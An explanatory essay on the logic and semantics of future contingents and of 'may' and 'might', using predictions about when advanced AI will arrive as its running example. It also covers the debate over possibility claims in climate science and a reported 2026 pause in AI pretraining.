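P3 fails. The claim "In 2025 advanced AI was going to arrive by 2040" is not settled in 2026, because it is true on history 2 and false on history 4, even though it looks like a claim about the past. Ockham held that only claims that are really about the past are settled. Later philosophers have called these "hard" facts, for example, that researchers trained a certain model in 2025. They have called facts about the past "soft" if they depend on the future, for example, that researchers trained the model ten years before the first advanced AI arrived.

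The most natural reply to fatalism is that people cannot change the past but may still be able to affect whether an old prediction was right. Critics answer that if the prediction was true in 2025, something in 2025 must have made it true, and that whatever made it true would be a hard fact.

The more serious gap is that a speaker in 2026 is in all four histories, so knowing that a claim is true on history 2 does not settle whether the speaker has said something true. Sandu, Proietti and Rivenc, in *Bivalence and future contingency*, trace the difficulty to the system's neutrality about whether there is an actual future. Belnap and his colleagues accept the consequence and hold that a future contingent has no truth value until someone specifies a history. Others keep Ockham's clauses and add a rule for getting from truth on a history to plain truth.

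### True on all histories, false on all, or neither

Under a rule Richmond Thomason proposed in 1970, known as supervaluationism, a claim is true at a moment if it is true on every possible history through that moment, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. "Advanced AI will arrive by 2040" is neither true nor false in 2026. But "advanced AI either will or won't arrive by 2040" is true, because one half or the other is true on each history. In Łukasiewicz's system, that claim would also be neither true nor false.

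One drawback is that an "or" statement can be true when neither of its parts is. Reasoning with "if" also becomes odd. Whenever "advanced AI will arrive by 2040" is true in Thomason's sense, "it is settled that advanced AI will arrive by 2040" is true too, so the second follows validly from the first. In ordinary logic, that would guarantee that "if advanced AI will arrive by 2040, then it is settled that it will" is true. Here it doesn't, because in 2026 the conditional is false on history 2.

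The theory also makes being true nearly the same as being inevitable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two friends, Rob and Bob, at a racecourse. Bob has bet on a horse named Frisco, and during the race Rob tells him that Frisco will win. "I really hope that's true", Bob replies. He is hoping that Frisco wins, not that the result is already settled.

### One history marked in advance

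Ockham held an older view, that one of the open histories is the one that will actually happen. Belnap and Mitchell Green called that history the "thin red line". The prediction "advanced AI will arrive by 2040" is true if that history is history 2 and false if it is history 4, though nobody in 2026 can tell which it is. Bob can hope that the history that will happen includes a win for Frisco without hoping that the win is settled.

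There are two ways to build the line into a theory, and they have different consequences for "may". The simpler way puts it in the meaning of "will":

> Fp is true at a moment if and only if p is true at some later moment on the red line.

This is the absolute recursive version. It is "absolute" because the tree has a single red line, and "recursive" because the line is part of the meaning of every "will", even one deep inside a longer sentence. It gives strange results at moments off the line. Suppose the line follows history 4. If development had continued in 2027, advanced AI would have been bound to arrive, in 2028 or 2035. Yet "advanced AI will arrive" would have been false, because no later moment on either of those histories is on the line.

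One remedy gives every moment its own line, including moments that never come about. The line from 2026 might follow history 4, while the line from a 2027 in which development continued would follow history 1. This fixes the last example but creates another problem. If advanced AI arrives on history 1, someone there could correctly say in 2028, "advanced AI has arrived, but in 2026 it was not going to".

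The other way keeps Ockham's clauses unchanged and uses the line only to evaluate whole claims. A whole claim is true in 2026 if and only if it is true in 2026 on the history that the line follows. "Will" inside a longer sentence then works as it does for Ockhamists, which avoids most of the logical problems.

MacFarlane objects to any red line because it gives up the open future. If the line follows history 4, histories 1 to 3 will not happen, and he concludes that they are not real possibilities, only things that people can't rule out. This comes close to using Diodorus's definition of possibility. A supporter of the line can reply that history 1 won't happen but could, just as a person who stays at home could have gone out. MacFarlane's better point is that "won't happen" makes sense only to someone located at a moment in the tree, whereas a theory of the whole tree describes it from outside.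 Metaphysicians dispute whether the world contains a fact about which history is coming, beyond the present facts and the laws, and forecasting is unlikely to resolve that dispute.

### Truth that depends on when someone checks

MacFarlane's own theory, relativism, starts from two judgments that seem to conflict. In 2026 it seems wrong to call the prediction "by 2040" either true or false, since nothing favors one group of histories over the other. But once advanced AI has arrived in 2035, it seems wrong to deny that the prediction was true. MacFarlane keeps both judgments by making truth depend on when someone assesses the claim as well as on when someone made it:

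Suppose someone makes a claim at one moment and we assess it at a later one. The claim is true if and only if, on every history that passes through the later moment, it is true at the moment it was made.

It is false if it is false on all those histories, and otherwise neither true nor false. If the two moments are the same, this is exactly Thomason's rule. The drawback is that the same utterance can lack a truth value for one assessor and be true for another, without either being mistaken.

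### The verdicts in 2026

The table applies each theory to the four-history tree.

| Theory | "Will arrive by 2040" | "Will arrive some day" | "May arrive some day" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diodorus | true if history 1 or 2 happens, otherwise false | true if history 1, 2 or 3 happens, otherwise false | same as "will arrive some day" |
| Łukasiewicz | indeterminate | indeterminate | true |
| Peircean | false | false | true with the weak operator f, false as ◇F |
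| Todd | false | false | true if it means "arrives on some open future" |
| Ockhamist | true on histories 1 and 2, false on 3 and 4 | true on histories 1–3, false on 4 | true on every history |
| Supervaluationist | neither | neither | true |
| Relativist, assessed in 2026 | neither | neither | true |
| Thin red line in the meaning of "will" | true if the line follows history 1 or 2, otherwise false | true if it follows history 1, 2 or 3, otherwise false | same as "will arrive some day" |
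| Thin red line used only at the end | as in the row above | as in the row above | true |

Without a date, the prediction also comes true on history 3. But as long as history 4 is open, "will arrive some day" is a future contingent, just as "will arrive by 2040" is. The AI Futures Project's claim that AGI "will eventually be built" is therefore plainly true now only if there is already a fact about which history will happen, or if no history without AGI is still open. Whether people may still assert such a claim, or bet on it, is a separate question, and a pressing one for anyone who thinks the claim is false, or neither true nor false.

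### Looking back from 2036

Suppose history 2 unfolds and advanced AI arrives in 2035. In 2036, someone looks up the 2026 prediction that it would arrive by 2040. Only history 2 passes through that moment, so the prediction is true for an Ockhamist who evaluates it there and for a relativist who assesses it there. The relativist could already have called it true in 2027, because once development continued, every open history had an arrival by 2040.

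The result would be different in 2036 on history 3, when histories 3 and 4 are both still open. The relativist would call the "by 2040" claim false, because advanced AI doesn't arrive by then on either history. But "advanced AI will arrive some day", said in 2026, would still be neither true nor false.

Peirceans and Todd must tell the forecaster that her prediction "by 2040" was false in 2026, even though advanced AI arrived in 2035. MacFarlane finds this very hard to accept, and so will most people who keep records of forecasts.

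Todd answers by attacking the principle behind the complaint, which he calls retro-closure: if something is the case, then it was going to be the case. He and Brian Rabern ask what the principle would imply for a being who always believes all truths and no falsehoods. If advanced AI has arrived, then by retro-closure it was true in 2026 that it would, so the being must have expected it in 2026. The being must likewise have expected everything else that ever happens, which is hard to reconcile with a future that was open. Todd and Rabern don't argue that such a being exists, only that the meaning of "will" should not rule one out. MacFarlane concedes that his kind of view limits what one can say about omniscience, but considers this much less serious than having to tell successful forecasters that they were wrong. That seems right, since people say "you were right" every day and rarely need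 to describe the beliefs of an omniscient being.

Supervaluationists do better here than one might expect. For them, the prediction was neither true nor false in 2026. But in 2036 they can say "advanced AI was going to arrive by 2040", because it is true on the only history left. MacFarlane himself observes that they can also say "what you asserted was true", provided that "true" applies to the content of the assertion and works like an ordinary word of the language.

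This weakens the case for relativism. Heck (2006), in *MacFarlane on Relative Truth*, argues that sentences such as "what Bill said is true" depend on context in a familiar way, which would explain why the verdict changes without positing a new kind of truth. *Sea Battle Semantics* likewise defends the view that standard semantics, with some sentences neither true nor false, can accommodate both judgments that MacFarlane started from. Relativism still explains why the forecaster does not have to take back her original assertion in 2036, whereas a supervaluationist has to add that she was right about the future although her sentence was not true when she used it.

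If the red line follows history 2, the answer is simplest, since the prediction was true all along. If it follows history 4, the theory implies that someone in 2036 on history 2, surrounded by advanced AI, should call the prediction false. MacFarlane makes the same objection using a forecast of sun in Berkeley, judged by someone who can feel the rain. Some defenders reply that if history 4 is the actual one, nobody is ever in 2036 on history 2 to judge the prediction. That reply works for people who think only actual things exist, but the theory then explains little about what people would have been right to think if things had gone differently.

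People can still score forecasts without settling this dispute, because a scorer only has to check whether advanced AI arrived before the deadline. All sides can agree on that in 2036. They disagree only about whether the prediction was already true in 2026.

### Why "may" mostly escapes the dispute

"Will arrive by 2040" causes trouble because its truth in 2026 depends on which history one considers. "May arrive some day" requires only that advanced AI arrives on some history that passes through 2026, so its truth in 2026 doesn't depend on which history unfolds. Even on history 4, where advanced AI never comes, it was true in 2026 that it might. The claim is about what is open in 2026, not what will happen later, so it is already settled. Ockhamists, supervaluationists, relativists and those who use the red line only at the end all count it as true.

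Peirceans agree, but they have to be careful about how they write it. Their "will" already looks at every history, so putting ◇ in front of it adds nothing: ◇Fp asks whether there is a history on which it is true that every history contains an arrival. In 2026 there isn't, because of history 4. To say that advanced AI may arrive they need a second, weaker future operator:

> fp is true at a moment if and only if p is true at some later moment on at least one history through that moment.

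This is less artificial than it looks, because the English sentence "advanced AI may arrive" contains no "will", and so there is no strong reason to translate it as "possibly, it will arrive". Todd's "will" works the same way, and he too can say that an arrival is open without saying that "advanced AI will arrive" may be true.

When the red line is part of the meaning of "will", ◇Fp really is equivalent to Fp, as it was for Diodorus. ◇ brings in other histories, but "will" is still evaluated on the line. If the line follows history 4, "advanced AI may arrive some day" is therefore false in 2026, even though three histories with an arrival are open. Giving each moment its own line doesn't help, because the line still depends only on the moment. Sandu and colleagues show that in that version "it will" is equivalent to "it is settled that it will". They suggest adding further future operators,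 which is the Peirceans' solution. Using the line only at the end avoids the problem.

Torben Braüner, Per Hasle and Peter Øhrstrøm explored a more unusual version in 2000, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Each moment has its own line, and a history counts as possible at a moment only if the line of every later moment on that history follows it. Suppose a smaller tree has only histories 3 and 4, which separate immediately after a fork in 2027. At every moment up to and including the fork, the line follows history 4. After the fork, each moment's line follows the history that the moment is on. In 2026 history 3 doesn't count as possible, because the line at the fork follows history 4. At the fork itself history 3 does count, because only the lines of later moments matter. Since advanced AI arrives only in history 3, it can't arrive as of 2026 but may arrive as of 2027,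 although nothing has happened to make it more likely. This result is consistent, but it is a good reason to prefer the ordinary rule that every history through a moment is possible at that moment.

The last exception arises if the universe is deterministic. Only one history is then open at any moment, so the tree is a single line. On every theory in the table, "advanced AI may arrive some day" is then true if and only if advanced AI will arrive, and Diodorus was right about historical possibility. A determinist can still use "may" to say something weaker than "will", but only in the sense that nobody knows enough to rule the arrival out.

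## Two meanings of "may" and how each changes with time

"Advanced AI may arrive some day" can be a claim about the world or about what people know. On the historical reading, it means that advanced AI arrives on at least one history that is still open. On the epistemic reading, it means that some body of knowledge, usually the speaker's, does not rule out its arrival. As time passes, historical possibilities can only disappear, while epistemic ones can also come back.

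English uses the same words for both meanings, so often only what the speaker says next shows the difference. Suppose a woman says in 2036 that advanced AI might have arrived by now. If she adds "perhaps a company is keeping it secret", she means she doesn't know whether it has arrived. If she adds "but governments stopped the work in 2027", she knows it hasn't arrived and means that it once could have.

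### Each without the other

Advanced AI can be epistemically possible without being historically possible. In a deterministic universe where history 4 is the only open history, advanced AI cannot arrive, but nobody in 2026 knows enough to rule out its arrival.

An undiscovered obstacle has the same effect even if the universe is not deterministic. Suppose an unknown physical limit means that no computer will ever be fast enough. Then advanced AI arrives on no open history, and the four-history tree shows only what people wrongly take to be open. Abusch's *Temporal and Circumstantial Dependence in Counterfactual Modals* describes a similar case. A storm blew down one of two old trees in front of a house. It fell onto the driveway, and its broken trunk was rotten inside. The husband argued that it could have fallen onto his office and killed him, so they should cut down the other tree. The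 wife replied that, according to the tree specialist, the position of the rot meant that the fallen tree could only have fallen away from the house. If the specialist was right, there was never an open history on which it hit the office, but nobody could rule out such a history until someone examined the trunk.

The reverse case, a historical possibility that someone's knowledge rules out, is harder to find. Every open history has the same past and present, so only knowledge of the undecided future could exclude one. A minister who has firmly resolved to ban AI development next month may know that it will stop, although she could still change her mind. If so, arrival in 2028 is historically possible, but her knowledge rules it out. Philosophers who think that claims about an undecided future are not yet true must deny that she knows this, since nobody can know what isn't true. Hindsight gives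 a less controversial example. If development stops in 2027, people in 2036 will know that advanced AI did not arrive in 2035, although its arrival that year was still historically possible in 2026.

### When the possibility holds and when the event happens

That last example involves two dates, 2026 for the possibility and 2035 for the arrival. In 2002 the linguist Cleo Condoravdi based an account of modals (words such as "may" and "must") on this distinction. Thomas's *Circumstantial modality and the diversity condition* explains the account in detail. A modal's temporal perspective is the time at which the possibilities are assessed, and its temporal orientation is the time at which the event happens. In "John must pay his rent tomorrow", the obligation holds now and the payment happens tomorrow.

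Whether a sentence with "may" or "might" is about the present or the future depends partly on the verb. "Anna might be sick" is about now, while "Anna might win the game" is about later. "Arrive" works like "win", so "advanced AI may arrive" is about the future even though it doesn't contain "will".

Adding "have" makes the sentence ambiguous, because "have" can move either the event or the perspective into the past. "Advanced AI might have arrived" can mean that it is now possible that advanced AI arrived earlier, or that it was once possible that advanced AI would arrive later. Condoravdi distinguished these meanings using "already", which requires the first, and "still", which goes with the second. The table applies this distinction to three sentences said in 2036.

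| Said in 2036 | Possibilities assessed in | Arrival | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Advanced AI may arrive" | 2036 | after 2036 | historical or epistemic |
| "Advanced AI might already have arrived" | 2036 | before 2036 | epistemic |
| "In 2026, advanced AI could still have arrived by now" | 2026 | between 2026 and 2036 | historical |

"Advanced AI might have arrived by now" can have either of the last two meanings when it lacks "already" or "still", so the woman's next words mattered for telling which one she meant.

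An epistemic possibility can also be judged by what someone knew in the past, although many linguists have denied this. Chen et al. (2016) discuss an example from Kai von Fintel and Anthony Gillies. Sophie opens the freezer to get ice cream and finds none. Asked why she opened it, she says, "There might have been ice cream in the freezer." She now knows there wasn't any, but she didn't know that when she opened the door. Similarly, someone could explain in 2036 that a government prepared in 2026 because advanced AI might have been close, even if by then everyone knows that it wasn't.

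### Must the matter be unsettled?

Condoravdi used her diversity condition to explain why "might already have arrived" has no historical reading. Under this condition, a modal is appropriate only if the possibilities it covers include some on which the event happens and some on which it doesn't. All histories that pass through the present moment in 2036 are identical up to then, so advanced AI has already arrived on all of them or on none, and the condition fails. But what a speaker knows may be compatible both with its having arrived and with its not having arrived.

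The diversity condition also affects claims about the future. If development continues in 2027, advanced AI arrives on both of the remaining histories. ◇Fp is then true, since one such history is enough, but under the condition "advanced AI may arrive some day" is no longer appropriate in the historical sense. "It may arrive in 2028" is still appropriate, because it arrives in 2028 on only one of the two. In Thomas's version, the matter only has to be unsettled in some situation compatible with what the people talking take for granted, so people who haven't heard whether development continued can still say "may".

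Majdič (2024), in *Circumstantial Indirectness*, argues that diversity cannot be the reason why historical modals are about the future. Like most linguists, he counts "will" as a modal, and he gives three examples in which it does not behave as the condition predicts:

- "In 1 hour, 60 minutes will have passed" sounds fine, although no open history could make it false.
- Al won an Olympic medal last year. A friend can tell him that by the end of his life he will have won at least one, although that is already settled.
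- Someone who says that a ship will arrive tomorrow was wrong if it doesn't, and cannot defend herself by pointing out that she only said "will". A word that commits the speaker to an event shouldn't also have to signal that the event is in doubt.

Majdič's alternative adapts von Fintel and Gillies's theory of "must", which people use for conclusions they have inferred rather than observed. Facts about the past and present directly answer some questions, such as whether Al has won a medal by now. A historical modal cannot apply to a claim if the answers to these questions always decide whether the claim is true. They always decide claims about the past and present, so the modal has to be about the future. They don't always decide whether Al will have won a medal by the end of his life. They do in his case because he has already won one, but if he hadn't, the question would still be open.

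On this view, but not on the diversity account, people can say "advanced AI may arrive some day" even when they know that development has continued, because the matter would have stayed open if development had stopped. The diversity account seems closer to ordinary usage here, since all of Majdič's examples use "will", and "in one hour, 60 minutes may have passed" sounds wrong. He could reply that it sounds wrong only because a speaker who is certain ought to use the stronger word. But taken literally, his formal definition excludes his own first example, because a claim that is true whatever happens, such as the one about 60 minutes, counts as already decided by any set of facts.

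### Choosing which facts to hold fixed

Historical possibility takes into account every fact up to the time of assessment, but people often hold fixed only some of those facts. Abusch imagines that in week 11 of the football season every player on the Buffalo team has a broken leg. There is then no open history in which the team reaches the playoffs, but a sportswriter can still truly say that "mathematically" it could have. The writer is considering only the results so far, the schedule and the league's rules. The husband in the earlier example likewise considered how rotten the tree was but not where the rot was.

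Abusch treats historical possibility as the special case in which all the facts count. Determinists can therefore still use "could", since some of the facts can leave several courses of events open even if all of them together leave only one. She also argues that claims with "could" are not always about anyone's ignorance. Suppose a tree falls in a part of a forest that nobody has ever visited and narrowly misses some rare orchids. The claim that it could have fallen on them can be true even though nobody had any beliefs about the tree at the time.

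Many claims about AI have this form. "On current trends in computing power, advanced AI may arrive by 2040" can be true even if something else, such as an undiscovered obstacle, already rules out arrival by then. A listener needs to know which facts the speaker has left out.

Replacing "might" with "can" helps separate claims about the world from claims about knowledge. Thomas takes an example from Fabrice Nauze about a traveler who knows that the local climate suits hydrangeas and that earlier settlers carried hydrangea seeds, but doesn't know whether the soil is suitable. She can say that hydrangeas might be growing there, but not that they can grow there, because that depends on the soil. Similarly, someone who doesn't know whether today's methods are good enough can say that companies might build advanced AI with them, but can't yet say that companies can do so.

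### Losing and regaining possibilities

Every history that passes through a moment in 2027 also passes through the present moment in 2026, because each moment has only one past. Anything that is historically possible in 2027 was therefore already possible in 2026. If a breakthrough was possible before it happened, so was an arrival of advanced AI that depended on it. This argument applies only to claims with fixed dates. If development stops in 2027, arrival "within ten years" is impossible in 2040 but possible in 2050, because of history 3.

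Epistemic possibilities change when information changes. The table follows both kinds of possibility in a hypothetical scenario where AI development stops in 2027. The last two columns show what is compatible with the information people accept at the time.

| Year | What happens | Historical: by 2040 | Historical: some day | Epistemic: by 2040 | Epistemic: some day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | development is under way | yes | yes | yes | yes |
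| 2027 | companies secretly stop development | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 2028 | inspectors report that it has stopped for decades | no | yes | no | yes |
| 2030 | mathematicians publish an apparent proof that advanced AI is impossible | no | yes | no | no |
| 2032 | a student finds an error in the proof | no | yes | no | yes |
| 2034 | a journalist discovers that the inspectors never visited the companies | no | yes | yes | yes |

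By 2034 people again think that advanced AI may arrive by 2040, although this stopped being historically possible in 2027. Their new uncertainty is reasonable, but it doesn't make arrival by 2040 historically possible again.

The mistaken proof removed an epistemic possibility only if "knowledge" is taken loosely to mean what people accept, as it is in the table. On a strict view, the flawed proof never gave anyone knowledge that advanced AI was impossible, so the arrival of advanced AI stayed epistemically possible throughout, and people were wrong to deny that in 2030.

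People can also regain epistemic possibilities by forgetting, even on the strict view. Boylan's *What the Future ‘Might’ Brings* describes Alice, who leaves her keys in the kitchen on Monday night and knows that by morning she will have forgotten where they are. On Tuesday she can truly say that they might be on the nightstand. But it sounds wrong for her to say on Monday, "Tomorrow my keys might be in the bedroom", although she can say that tomorrow she will think they might be there.

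Boylan explains this by saying that what "might" be true depends on everything the person has learned since last forgetting something relevant. When Alice talks on Monday about Tuesday, what she knows on Monday still counts. After she forgets, the period starts again. So within a single context, epistemic possibilities only shrink, as historical ones do, and they return only when the context changes. Boylan tentatively suggests that epistemic possibility may be a kind of historical possibility, restricted to facts about people's evidence. Not everyone shares the judgments behind his theory, since some people accept Alice's sentence when it explains what she will do, as in "I'll look in my bedroom because the keys might be there".

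On the historical reading, the answer to Prior's question, "When was it possible?", is that arrival by 2040 was possible until development stopped in 2027. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also defines a "past historical possibility" as something that is historically possible now or was at some earlier time. Such a possibility never lapses, so in 2050 it will still be true that advanced AI could once have arrived by 2040, but this is uninformative unless the speaker adds when it was possible. The epistemic reading also requires saying for whom it was possible, since in 2027 the companies in the story knew something that the public didn't.

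### A six-week delay

In the tree, the fork in 2027 depends partly on what people choose. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes a similar point about AI's dangers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and societies do, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. The date when advanced AI arrives also depends on what developers and societies do.

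Anthropic made a small choice of this kind in November 2026, when it delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. According to the announcement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay runs from November to January and is mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that no incident prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary.

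A six-week delay in one training run delays advanced AI by less than six weeks, because the company's other research continues. In the AI Futures Project's model, the median delay to dangerous capabilities is only 2–3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", but he is comparing it with the few months that usually separate the leading American companies.

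Waiting periods, during which a company is not allowed to use a new model to improve later ones, would have larger effects. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland estimates that if such a wait stayed in force throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A 60–90 day wait, starting in January 2027 and applied to every model improvement, would delay them by about two months and 3.5–5 months, respectively.

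Anthropic's decision closed every history in which it began pretraining that model in November. But if at least one history is still open for each year in which advanced AI might have arrived, the decision did not change the truth of any claim of the form "it may arrive in 2028". An estimated delay of 2–3 days mainly changes how probable the various dates are. Stopping development altogether removes whole years from the tree, including 2028 and 2035.

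Until the announcement, outsiders could not rule out that pretraining had begun on schedule, so for them a November start was still epistemically possible after the company had decided against it. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, a November start may already have been impossible when the company announced its restraint.

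### "It will, but it might not"

If truth is relative to a history, both halves of "Advanced AI will arrive by 2040, but it might not" can be true together, even though the sentence sounds like a contradiction. On history 2, advanced AI arrives by 2040, and in 2026 histories on which it doesn't are still open.

In *The Modal Future*, Cariani starts from Seth Yalcin's explanation of a similar sentence, "It's raining but it might not be". On this explanation, a body of information supports a claim if the claim is true in every situation compatible with that information. Information that supports "it's raining" rules out every situation in which it isn't raining, but "it might not be" requires at least one to remain possible. So both halves can be true, but no body of information supports both.

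Extending this to "will" exposed a fault in Cariani's own theory. On that theory, "will" selects one of the historically open histories, and the sentence is true if the event happens on it. If the history under consideration is open, "will" selects that one. In the first version of the theory, the context in which someone speaks fixes the set of open histories, whichever history is under consideration. Suppose development has continued in 2027, so that only histories 1 and 2 are open, but the public hasn't heard and thinks history 4 may be the real one. "It's possible that advanced AI will never arrive" should then be true in the epistemic sense. But when we consider history 4, "will" can select only history 1 or history 2, and advanced AI arrives on both, so the theory wrongly makes the sentence false. For the same reason, it wrongly implies that the public's information supports "advanced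 AI will arrive", and the explanation of the contradiction fails.

Cariani considers three repairs.

- **Let "will" select from whatever the information leaves open.** This explains the contradiction, but it makes "will" partly a word about knowledge. "Would", which seems closely related, isn't about knowledge in "it would have arrived if they had continued". And "it is settled that" has the same fault as "will" but clearly cannot have the same repair. Cariani rejects this option.
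- **Work out the open histories afresh for each situation.** History 4 is then open when one considers history 4, and "will" selects it. This also explains the contradiction when "might" is epistemic, and Cariani adopts it. It doesn't explain why "It will rain, but there is some objective chance that it won't" sounds wrong, because both halves are true on some histories and information could support both.
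- **Add a limit on the information.** If the information leaves one history open, it must also leave open every history that has not yet branched off from it. No information of this kind supports both "it will" and a historical "it might not".

A serious drawback of the third repair, which Cariani combines with the second, is that nobody could have information that supports a plain prediction about something they know to be undecided. Suppose someone's information supports "advanced AI will arrive by 2040". Under the limit, it must arrive by 2040 on every history that is open in any situation she considers possible, so her information also supports "advanced AI is bound to arrive by 2040". Cariani describes a closely related assumption as "dangerously close to a form of skepticism about the future". He also observes that "Suppose that it will rain but there is some objective chance that it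 won't" sounds much better than asserting the same thing. This suggests that the historical version is not a contradiction, and that the oddity comes more from asserting it.

Mikhail Kissine pointed out a different difficulty for theories on which "will" means "on every open possibility". On these theories, "it will, but it might be that it won't" is contradictory if whatever is possible from the standpoint of an open possibility is itself open. Ruling out "it's not the case that it will, but it might be that it will" also requires any two open possibilities to be open from each other's standpoint. Together these assumptions make "it might be that it will" equivalent to "it will", so "might" no longer weakens a prediction.

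None of this affects predictions in which "will" and "might not" have different deadlines. "AGI will eventually be built, but it might not be built soon" sounds fine, and information can support both halves. Someone who has some doubt that AGI will ever come can avoid the problem by saying that it will probably come but might not.

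## What evidence supports the claim that something may happen

On the epistemic reading, "advanced AI may arrive some day" means that nothing people know rules it out. The evidence for this is good. Human brains show that physical systems can do the work expected of advanced AI, machines already do much of it, and nobody has found anything that would prevent them from doing the rest. "Advanced AI may arrive by 2030" also needs evidence about how fast progress is and how fast it could become.

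Philosophers disagree about how much evidence someone needs to claim that something may happen. Their most developed debate concerns climate projections, because climate scientists have to advise governments about outcomes whose probabilities they cannot reliably estimate. Gregor Betz, a philosopher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, has been central to this debate. *What's the worst case?* (Betz 2010) starts from the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between situations where people can say what will happen, situations where they can give probabilities, and situations where they can say only what is possible.

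### Who has the burden of proof

Betz contrasts two rules for deciding which outcomes to count as possible. Curry (2010), a blog post by the climate scientist Judith Curry, explains them roughly as follows:

- Modal inductivism: accept that something may happen only if you can positively infer this from relevant background knowledge.
- Modal falsificationism: accept that something may happen unless it is incompatible with background knowledge.

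Scientists who follow modal falsificationism first invent as many scenarios as they can, by any means they like, and then try to show that some are impossible. Curry (2019) points out that modal falsificationism and modal inductivism put the burden of proof on opposite sides. Suppose two people disagree about whether advanced AI may arrive by 2030, and neither has any evidence. They should accept that it may arrive by then if they follow modal falsificationism, but not if they follow modal inductivism.

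Modal inductivism, which *Underdetermination, Model-ensembles and Surprises* (Betz, 2009) calls "severely flawed", misses surprises. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, based its range for future sea-level rise entirely on model simulations, even though scientists knew at the time that the models did not represent the melting of the polar ice sheets. *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning* (Betz, 2016) calls this mistake a "verificationist fallacy", which means concluding that an outcome is impossible because nobody has shown that it is possible.

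Modal falsificationism admits too much, because people who know less have to accept more scenarios as possible. *What range of future scenarios should climate policy be based on?* (Betz 2009) concedes that climate scientists who follow this rule cannot find a robust upper bound on future warming. Betz takes this as a reason to cut emissions even more drastically, not to drop the rule.

The philosopher Joel Katzav is more critical of views that treat anything not yet ruled out as possible. In *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, Katzav (2025) imagines a child wondering whether the six-year-old next door hacked into his offline Minecraft world while the computer was off and improved the graphics, which go back to normal whenever anyone in the family looks. Nothing a six-year-old knows about hacking rules this out. Someone who took all such possibilities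 seriously would have too many to think about, and most of them could never happen.

### Grades of possibility

Betz's solution is to stop sorting outcomes into just two groups. Betz (2009), in *Varieties of Possibility*, argues that a richer vocabulary avoids having to choose between the rules. In his scheme, an outcome is

- verified if someone has shown that it is consistent with background knowledge,
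- merely articulated if someone has described it but nobody has shown whether it is consistent or not, and
- refuted if someone has shown that it is inconsistent.

An outcome that nobody has thought of has no grade, although it may still happen.

These grades rest on a definition that includes a date. A statement is seriously possible at time t if and only if it is consistent with all background knowledge at t. This is why someone can say "a stock-market crash was a serious possibility two years ago" even though no crash occurred. A claim's grade can also change over time. For example, "Advanced AI arrives by 2030" could be merely articulated in 2020, verified in 2026 and refuted in 2029.

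Verifying a possibility is hard because "the entire body of background knowledge" includes a lot. For AI it presumably includes what companies know about models they haven't released, which outsiders can't check. In an earlier commentary, *Chaos, Plurality, and Model Metrics in Climate Science*, Betz accepted that whatever happens in a climate simulation might happen in reality, so people should allow for at least the full spread of model results. By 2016 Betz was stricter, holding that a simulation verifies a possibility only if the model's assumptions are together consistent with what scientists know. Climate, energy and economic models all contain assumptions that scientists know to be false, so running a simulation isn't enough to verify a possibility.

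By that standard, *AI 2027* describes a merely articulated possibility, since even a detailed story can conflict with something known.

Curry refines the grades into a six-level scale with numbers from 0 to 1, which are not probabilities. An outcome that has happened before under comparable conditions scores at least 0.8. If experts seriously disagree about whether an outcome is possible at all, it scores below 0.1 and counts as "borderline impossible". The second rule is hard to defend because it would make advanced AI by 2030 borderline impossible as soon as enough experts denied that it could come so early, even without evidence.

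### Does a bare "may" waste information?

Corey Dethier, another philosopher of science, thinks that scientists who report only possibilities often say less than they know. He gives three arguments in *Against "Possibilist" Interpretations of Climate Models* (2023).

Every model contains false assumptions, but we can still learn about the world from many of them. For example, astronomers can calculate planets' speeds correctly while treating the planets as points, even though that assumption gets their densities wrong. Climate models from as far back as the 1970s were good at predicting how temperature would respond to greenhouse gases.

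Scientists also use models to work out what caused past warming. They use the models to estimate each possible cause's "fingerprint", the pattern of warming it would produce, and then find the mix of fingerprints that best fits the observed temperatures. This method might attribute 95% of the warming to greenhouse gases. But if models show only what is possible, scientists can conclude only that greenhouse gases possibly caused 95% of it.

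The last argument is that a scientist who reports only what the models have produced will probably say nothing about extreme outcomes. If the models were a fair sample, each would have a 5% chance of producing a result from the most extreme 5%. The chance that none of n models does so is 0.95 to the power n, which first falls below one half when n is 14. Real models have tended to cluster more tightly than a fair sample, so it would take more than 14 to make an extreme result more likely than not. Fitting a probability distribution lets the scientist say at least something about its tails.

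Katzav replies that Dethier has misread the case for possibilities. The problem is that nobody can tell what a model's past successes imply about its untested predictions, not that the models contain false assumptions. Nobody can tell because the main tool for working this out is the models themselves. Around 2010, for example, climate models could simulate a collapse this century of the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of ocean currents, only if researchers added about ten times the best estimates of the fresh water that had caused past collapses. A model's success in reproducing twentieth-century temperatures did not help researchers judge how much this fault mattered. And since the models shared the fault, their agreement was not independent evidence.

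Katzav adds that a low probability is a poor way to express ignorance. Geologists can give a supervolcanic eruption by 2100 a low probability because they know such eruptions are rare. Scientists don't yet know whether collapsing ice cliffs in Antarctica can add much to sea levels by 2100, so they don't have the same grounds for giving that a low probability.

Saying only that something "may" happen wastes information when people have a record of similar predictions and how they turned out, as they do for forecasts of how well next year's AI models will do on an existing test. Saying only "may" seems more reasonable for the arrival of advanced AI. As with the collapse of the ocean currents, nobody has seen it happen, and the forecasters who agree about it often rely on the same trends.

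### Possibilities don't add up

Katzav recommends possibility theory, a formal system in which each outcome has a degree of possibility between 0 and 1. A degree of 1 means that the outcome is fully possible, not that it is certain, and at least one outcome must have degree 1. The degree of "A or B" is the higher of the two degrees:

Π(A or B) = max(Π(A), Π(B))

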